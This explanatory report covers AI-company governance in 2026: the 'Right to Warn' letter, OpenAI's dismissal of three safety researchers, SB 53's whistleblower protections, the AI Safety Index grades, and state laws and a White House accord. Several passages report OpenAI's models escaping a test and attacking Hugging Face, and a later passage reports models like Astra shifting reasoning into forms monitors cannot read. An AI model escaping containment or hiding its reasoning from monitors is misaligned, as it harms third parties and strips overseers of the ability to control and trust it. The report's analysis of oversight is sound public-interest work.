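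The threat had worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. Some of the people who described the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power stayed anonymous because they feared for their shares. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. According to Longterm Wiki, a US senator then asked Altman for records of changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to disclose information.

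In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many AI dangers were not yet illegal. Some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", according to the letter as quoted by The Verge Today. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

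The signatories made four requests. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money people have earned. They should offer an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They should let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected. They should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

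The final request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides, perhaps wrongly, when the other routes have failed. The signatories partly addressed this by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. OpenAI largely met the first request by dropping its exit terms. The others were unresolved when a new round of protests began in 2026.

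### What staff pressure changed in 2026

By the summer of 2026 many more employees were willing to sign open letters. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni that autumn, and their subsequent letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, states that 394 of the signatories worked at the company.

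*Pacing the Frontier* was probably also easier to sign. It addressed a government, whereas "Right to Warn" accused employers of silencing their staff. It also did not ask any lab to slow down alone, so employees could support it even if they agreed with Anthropic that a lab pausing by itself only falls behind.

In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited the employees' letter when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg telling them to pause development. The Next Web counted several such letters from Congress and one bill with no prospect of passing, but no hearing, subpoena or rule. In September Amodei titled his own essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he gave other reasons for wanting a slowdown, so the employees may have influenced his title more than his opinion.

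A campaign inside OpenAI had a more definite result. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. Super PACs are US political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future expected another $25 million from the couple in early 2026. Brockman said the donation was personal, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

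At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, showed employees an OpenAI blog post saying that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction, and that he had no plans to give more.

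Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff with this reversal. Brockman's message supports that reading, since he apologised in it for the effect on employees. The dates make it a little less certain, because the second payment was due by the end of March and had not arrived when staff met Lehane in May. The couple may already have been hesitating.

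Leading the Future could manage without the money, because it had also received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). This was less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had already donated. The concession also didn't reduce OpenAI's sales or take up research time, so it is weak evidence that staff could have stopped a product launch in the same way.

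Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention than either campaign. On 8 September Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him under their own names. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

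Some lawmakers promoted a bill they had already written, which would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and others proposed a special committee. But the Republican leaders of both chambers gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong. The immediate effect in Congress was publicity and proposals, but no new law.

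Coxon may have had more influence on the companies. Four days after his post, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI was already under pressure to do something similar because of the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how much Coxon contributed. New York's city council also arranged for him to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of the large labs. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend only after the council's speaker warned that she could subpoena them.

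Coxon's warning was mainly about what people in the industry believed. That protected him from the accusation of leaking secrets but gave lawmakers little to investigate. People who know about a specific failure usually still work at the company and learned about it from confidential records.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that took part. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had coined the term "pacing" and helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

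OpenAI said publicly that all three had mishandled sensitive information. It did not publish individual reasons, so those given below come from the employees themselves.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI gave no examples and put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
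| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

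OpenAI told NPR that each of the three dismissed employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

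CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI referred to a "thorough investigation", but the company did not publish the findings. It may have good reasons for that, such as the employees' privacy or a possible lawsuit, but these do not explain why it would have told Korbak so little. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI spoke of a pattern of misconduct without connecting it to METR, while Korbak says METR was the only reason he heard. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI dismissed him without telling him most of its case, and he had no chance to answer it.

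Wang's case is the easiest to judge in principle. If her account is accurate, opening one email was a trivial mistake, and IT was more at fault than she was. If she read an executive's messages repeatedly, almost any employer would have dismissed her. The email system's records should show which is true, but only OpenAI has them.

More details emerged later in October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected the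 researchers of leaking its model designs.

Many people use disappearing messages for sensitive conversations, partly in case someone steals their phone, so using them is weak evidence of a leak. But disappearing messages also destroy the record that could have cleared the people using them, and a company has good reason to forbid them for work. OpenAI had cause to worry about leaks at the time, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

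The three also denied being the source for an article in The Information on 1 September about a secret technique behind Astra. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such techniques. This argument is plausible, but it can't prove that they weren't the source.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, asked OpenAI what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. By the end of October there was no report of a lawsuit by the three, and no independent body had published a finding about their dismissal.

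They had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four organisations in its November programme. Their fear that outsiders would get much narrower access was better founded, because OpenAI restricted which employees some of the evaluators could talk to.

### When the evidence is also a trade secret

Whatever the three did, their work involved a conflict between outside scrutiny and secrecy. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading its models' written reasoning. A new design may let a model do more of its thinking in a form people can't read, and the monitors would then miss more. Korbak had been investigating why models like Astra had become harder to monitor. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to prevent that.

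An outside evaluator might ask OpenAI why Astra's reasoning had become less informative. If an employee answers only that the company changed the model, the evaluator can't check whether the problem will get worse. But a full answer might include the design itself, which competitors could copy and which the company may have spent a lot of money developing.

The logs of the Hugging Face attack also involved stolen passwords and other people's private code. Publishing the logs unedited, as the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) seemed to want, could have harmed Hugging Face and its users again. Letting trusted investigators read them under a confidentiality agreement avoids most of that risk, but the public then has to rely on the investigators' judgement.

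Korbak and Balesni were working while OpenAI was still deciding what evaluators could see. They say they followed the norms of the time, and that Balesni coordinated his work with board members and senior executives. Korbak and colleagues deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI says its policies are clear. The dispute may therefore be more about who had approved sharing which details than about whether information left the company, since an outside investigation requires that some does.

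Rules written in advance would help both sides. For example, a lab could let staff discuss a model's observed behaviour with approved evaluators over a recorded channel, show evaluators design details only in a secure workspace, and withhold personal data unless the investigation requires it. If a manager refused a request, the evaluator could appeal to someone outside the product and research teams. The channel's records would also have protected Korbak, because he could have shown what he told METR.

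A drawback would be that people speak more carefully when their employer may read the conversation, and the three valued the informal trust between OpenAI's researchers and outside experts. But relying on that trust is risky for employees when the company can later decide that a conversation went too far. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

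### Where an employee can take a concern

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

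Whether SB 53 protects an employee also depends on whom they tell.

| Who hears the concern | What they can do | Main drawback | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Correct the problem at once | May be responsible for the deadline that caused it | Yes |
| The board | Overrule management | Usually depends on management for information | Large developers must pass on anonymous internal reports every quarter |
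| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Investigate and, in some cases, seek penalties | May be slow or lack technical knowledge | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | Judge the technical evidence | Usually cannot order a change | None specifically |
| Journalists or the public | Create political and commercial pressure | Nobody can take a secret back | None specifically |

Internal reports are the natural first step, since managers already have access to the confidential information and can act quickly, but OpenAI's recent experience shows how they can fail. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In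 its own account, OpenAI had emphasised warnings that did not reach the people in charge, but if the newspaper is right, at least one did.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to that committee, among others, but only after they had lost their jobs. The anonymous reporting process that SB 53 requires may bring such concerns to directors earlier. The company must also send the person who raised the concern monthly updates on its investigation. In a small specialist team, however, a detailed report may reveal who wrote it even if it is unsigned.

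Reporting to a regulator is the better choice when management is part of the problem. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent protected reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's old exit terms could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report a broken safety promise as a breach. But employees have less to report if the framework contains few firm promises, as with Anthropic's after February 2026.

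An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that a protected report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI's claim about repeated violations would have to meet that demanding standard. But the three would first have to identify a protected report. Korbak says the reason he heard was his communication with METR, which is not on the law's list of recipients.

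"Right to Warn" asked for protection when employees publish confidential information as a last resort. SB 53 does not include this protection, which would be hard to write into law without also protecting careless leaks. It would be easier to extend protection to disclosures made to approved evaluators, because they could examine technical evidence without making it public. Lawmakers would still have to decide who approves the evaluators, since a company that chose its own could exclude those its staff most wanted to talk to.

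## What studies, ratings and audits show across companies

Most of what outsiders know about conflicts inside AI labs comes from disputes that became public, and those may not be typical. Researchers and campaigners have tried to compare companies more systematically by counting their papers, analysing their documents and grading their policies. These comparisons still depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

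### What the labs publish about safety

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. To find the work on safety and reliability, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "alignment" and "testing", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to check the rest, which left 1,178 papers. They also used a model to sort these into eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, or risks after deployment.

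The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly happen before a release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities. The companies' priorities matter to the whole field because other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than the work of any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found the equivalent of 67 corporate papers out of 1,527, or 4 per cent. (A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper.) The 1,527 papers include all the companies' work on generative AI, and only about 16 per cent of it concerned safety or reliability, so the 4 per cent figure is not the share of corporate safety research that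 addresses high-stakes uses.

The figure for the universities was only 6 per cent, although they don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives are probably not the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main danger, and companies' control over the records of how people use their products. University researchers usually can't get access to millions of real conversations to study.

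The most striking gap is in research on how chatbots influence people. The search found about six corporate papers on subjects such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none on addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The sample ends a month before OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT that it had to withdraw.

However, that episode also shows why papers are a poor measure of safety effort. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one years earlier. Published research does not protect anyone until a product team uses it. Much useful safety work also never becomes a paper. Staff who repair faulty training tasks or block requests about biological weapons may prevent more harm than colleagues who publish. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, in which companies report many of their tests.

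Changes in publication rules also distort the count. Google DeepMind's output fell especially steeply between 2023 and 2024, but it may have published less of its work rather than done less. The study is better evidence of how little outsiders can learn about AI in actual use than of how hard the companies work on safety. To address this lack of access, it proposes that companies give approved researchers and auditors graded access to usage records, with some legal protection for sharing them.

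### Ethics suppression at four companies

A company can publish good research and employ a respected ethics team without being required to follow the team's advice. In a comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression", meaning that oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions.

Frimpong distinguishes suppression from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language or committees mainly to look responsible. Suppression can happen even at a company that means what it promises, because the problem is one of authority rather than sincerity. Exposing insincerity may help against ethics washing, but sincere managers who are short of time need reviewers with the power to delay them. Frimpong therefore recommends minimum testing periods and review bodies that can postpone a launch.

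The study lists five mechanisms. The examples below come from the disputes at Google and OpenAI, and most rest on evidence that Frimpong did not have, such as interviews with staff.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced escalation capacity | People can raise a concern but cannot change the decision | OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group |
| Temporal compression | Faster development leaves less time for review | OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into one week |
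| Strategic prioritisation | Speed and market position come first | OpenAI managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power |
| Organisational fragmentation | Many departments share responsibility, so nobody clearly has it | OpenAI leaders resumed a hacking test without knowing what other staff had seen |
| Visibility without authority | Public commitments carry little weight in decisions | Google's Ethical AI team was well known but had no authority over products |

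The last of these is hardly a mechanism, since it nearly repeats the definition of ethics suppression. The others are plausible, and the examples suggest that they occur. But Frimpong also concludes that competition weakened oversight at all four companies, which the study's design can't establish.

One problem is that Frimpong deliberately selected companies with documented controversies. Testing whether competition causes oversight to fail would also require companies that faced similar competition but whose oversight held, or a before-and-after comparison at the same company. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI delayed its largest training run, both under intense competition. Frimpong accepts that some organisations can resist the pressure, but the sample includes no such case.

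Public documents create another bias, though it is hard to say in which direction. Oversight looks weaker than it is when the press misses a launch that a reviewer delayed by a month, and stronger when it misses a concern that a manager suppressed. Frimpong, who analysed only public documents, acknowledges that they reveal little about internal decisions.

Microsoft is the weakest of the study's four cases. Frimpong found less visible conflict there but still treats the case as evidence that mature governance does not remove the risk. The testimony that Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had evaluated it would have been much stronger evidence. The study gives a good list of things to look for inside a company but does not show how common they are.

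### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies, including Elon Musk's xAI. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public material, and sent each of nine companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

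| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall (score out of 4.3) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

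Of the other four companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral is French and the other three are Chinese. Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI, for example, had a C+ in the previous edition, and its new score is only just below 2.3, the score for a C+.

xAI's decline is large enough to take seriously. Its score was 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and it fell from fourth place to seventh. xAI did not answer the new survey, so part of the drop may reflect silence rather than worse practice. But the experts also cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI has published a safety framework with risk thresholds, but no procedure links crossing a threshold to a decision about release,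 and nobody has a defined authority to decide.

The relative lack of disputes at xAI, compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, does not show that xAI balances safety and sales better. Such disputes can arise only if a company has safety researchers who might resign in protest or has made promises that critics can accuse it of breaking.

The experts also criticised the leaders. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. They also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

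Some companies object to the Index. Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Testing before release matters more for open models, because the developer can't recall them. After the previous edition, Google DeepMind said that its safety work would keep pace with its models' abilities, while xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI pointed to the frameworks, evaluations and research it shares, according to The American Bazaar. None of the companies disputed a particular grade in these replies.

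A more serious objection is that the Future of Life Institute is a campaign group and, as Axios notes, several of the expert graders share its concern about advanced AI. This probably makes the grades stricter, especially for existential safety, where no company scored above D+. It matters less for the companies' ranking, since the same people applied the same standards to all of them.

The experts ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, but soon afterwards, in July, the company's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. A company can evidently have the best public record on testing and still run its own tests unsafely. The Index's written findings were more informative than its grades. The Index reported that outside testers had finished testing OpenAI's models only after a period of broad internal use, and it urged the company to assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

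### What an outside audit would add

The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. An auditor with access to internal records could do both, for example by comparing the date of a risk assessment with the day staff began using the model, or by counting how often executives overruled a safety committee. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research mostly examine models and safeguards instead.

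According to the Index, almost no company has a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. Payment alone need not disqualify an auditor, since companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. Payment becomes a problem when management also chooses the auditor, defines the questions and decides what to publish, as OpenAI partly did with the investigators it invited after the Hugging Face attack.

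If auditors check whether a lab follows its own safety framework, the lab can pass by writing an easy one. Anthropic could comply fully with its current policy and still release a model that its 2023 policy would have held back. Auditors therefore need a minimum standard that the lab did not write, and they have to report to someone who can act on their findings.

### State laws and the White House Accord

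California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on advanced AI, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties under the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes those under the Illinois law.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must do or let others check | Who checks | From when |
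|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large developers of advanced models | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; summarise risks from internal use every quarter | State authorities | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | State authorities | 1 January 2027 |
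| SB 315, Illinois | Large developers of advanced models | Duties similar to the other states', plus an annual audit | State authorities and independent auditors | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal safety controls | Internal teams, outside auditors and company boards | Signed September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |

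The laws in California and New York mainly cover a lab's documents. Regulators see the framework, the summary or the incident report, but not the meeting at which executives chose a launch date. SB 53 also influences decisions somewhat, because it requires a company to follow its own framework, however strict or lax.

New York's shorter deadline could make a practical difference, because an early report helps officials warn other possible victims. If both laws had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, and the deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, New York would have received a report by 23 July and California by 4 August. The penalties are small for a company like OpenAI, which investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

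Illinois auditors should be able to look further inside a lab and find out how it applied its rules, provided they get the internal records. But an annual audit mostly examines decisions after they are made, and the first audits are more than a year away. A lab may release several generations of models before then. The audits will have more effect if managers act more carefully because they expect someone to read their emails about a rushed launch.

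The White House Accord is the earliest attempt to get outside auditors into all the leading American labs, and the one with the least legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. One signatory is linked to xAI, which has the lowest grade of any American lab in the Index. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names Musk's SpaceX among the six signatories, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI itself.

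On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which remains non-binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure. This may be a way to start quickly, but it lets the companies pick firms whose methods they already like.

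If the companies keep their promises, the accord could affect decisions inside a lab more directly than the state laws, because internal teams and boards can intervene before a launch. The accord itself imposes no legal penalty on a company that breaks its promises, although Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making it legally binding.

Neither the accord nor the duties in the table give an outside auditor the power to stop a model. Amodei's proposed federal law would let the government do so. For now, the conditions that Delaware and California set for OpenAI's restructuring come closest, because they preserve a committee that can halt a release, but they apply only to OpenAI.
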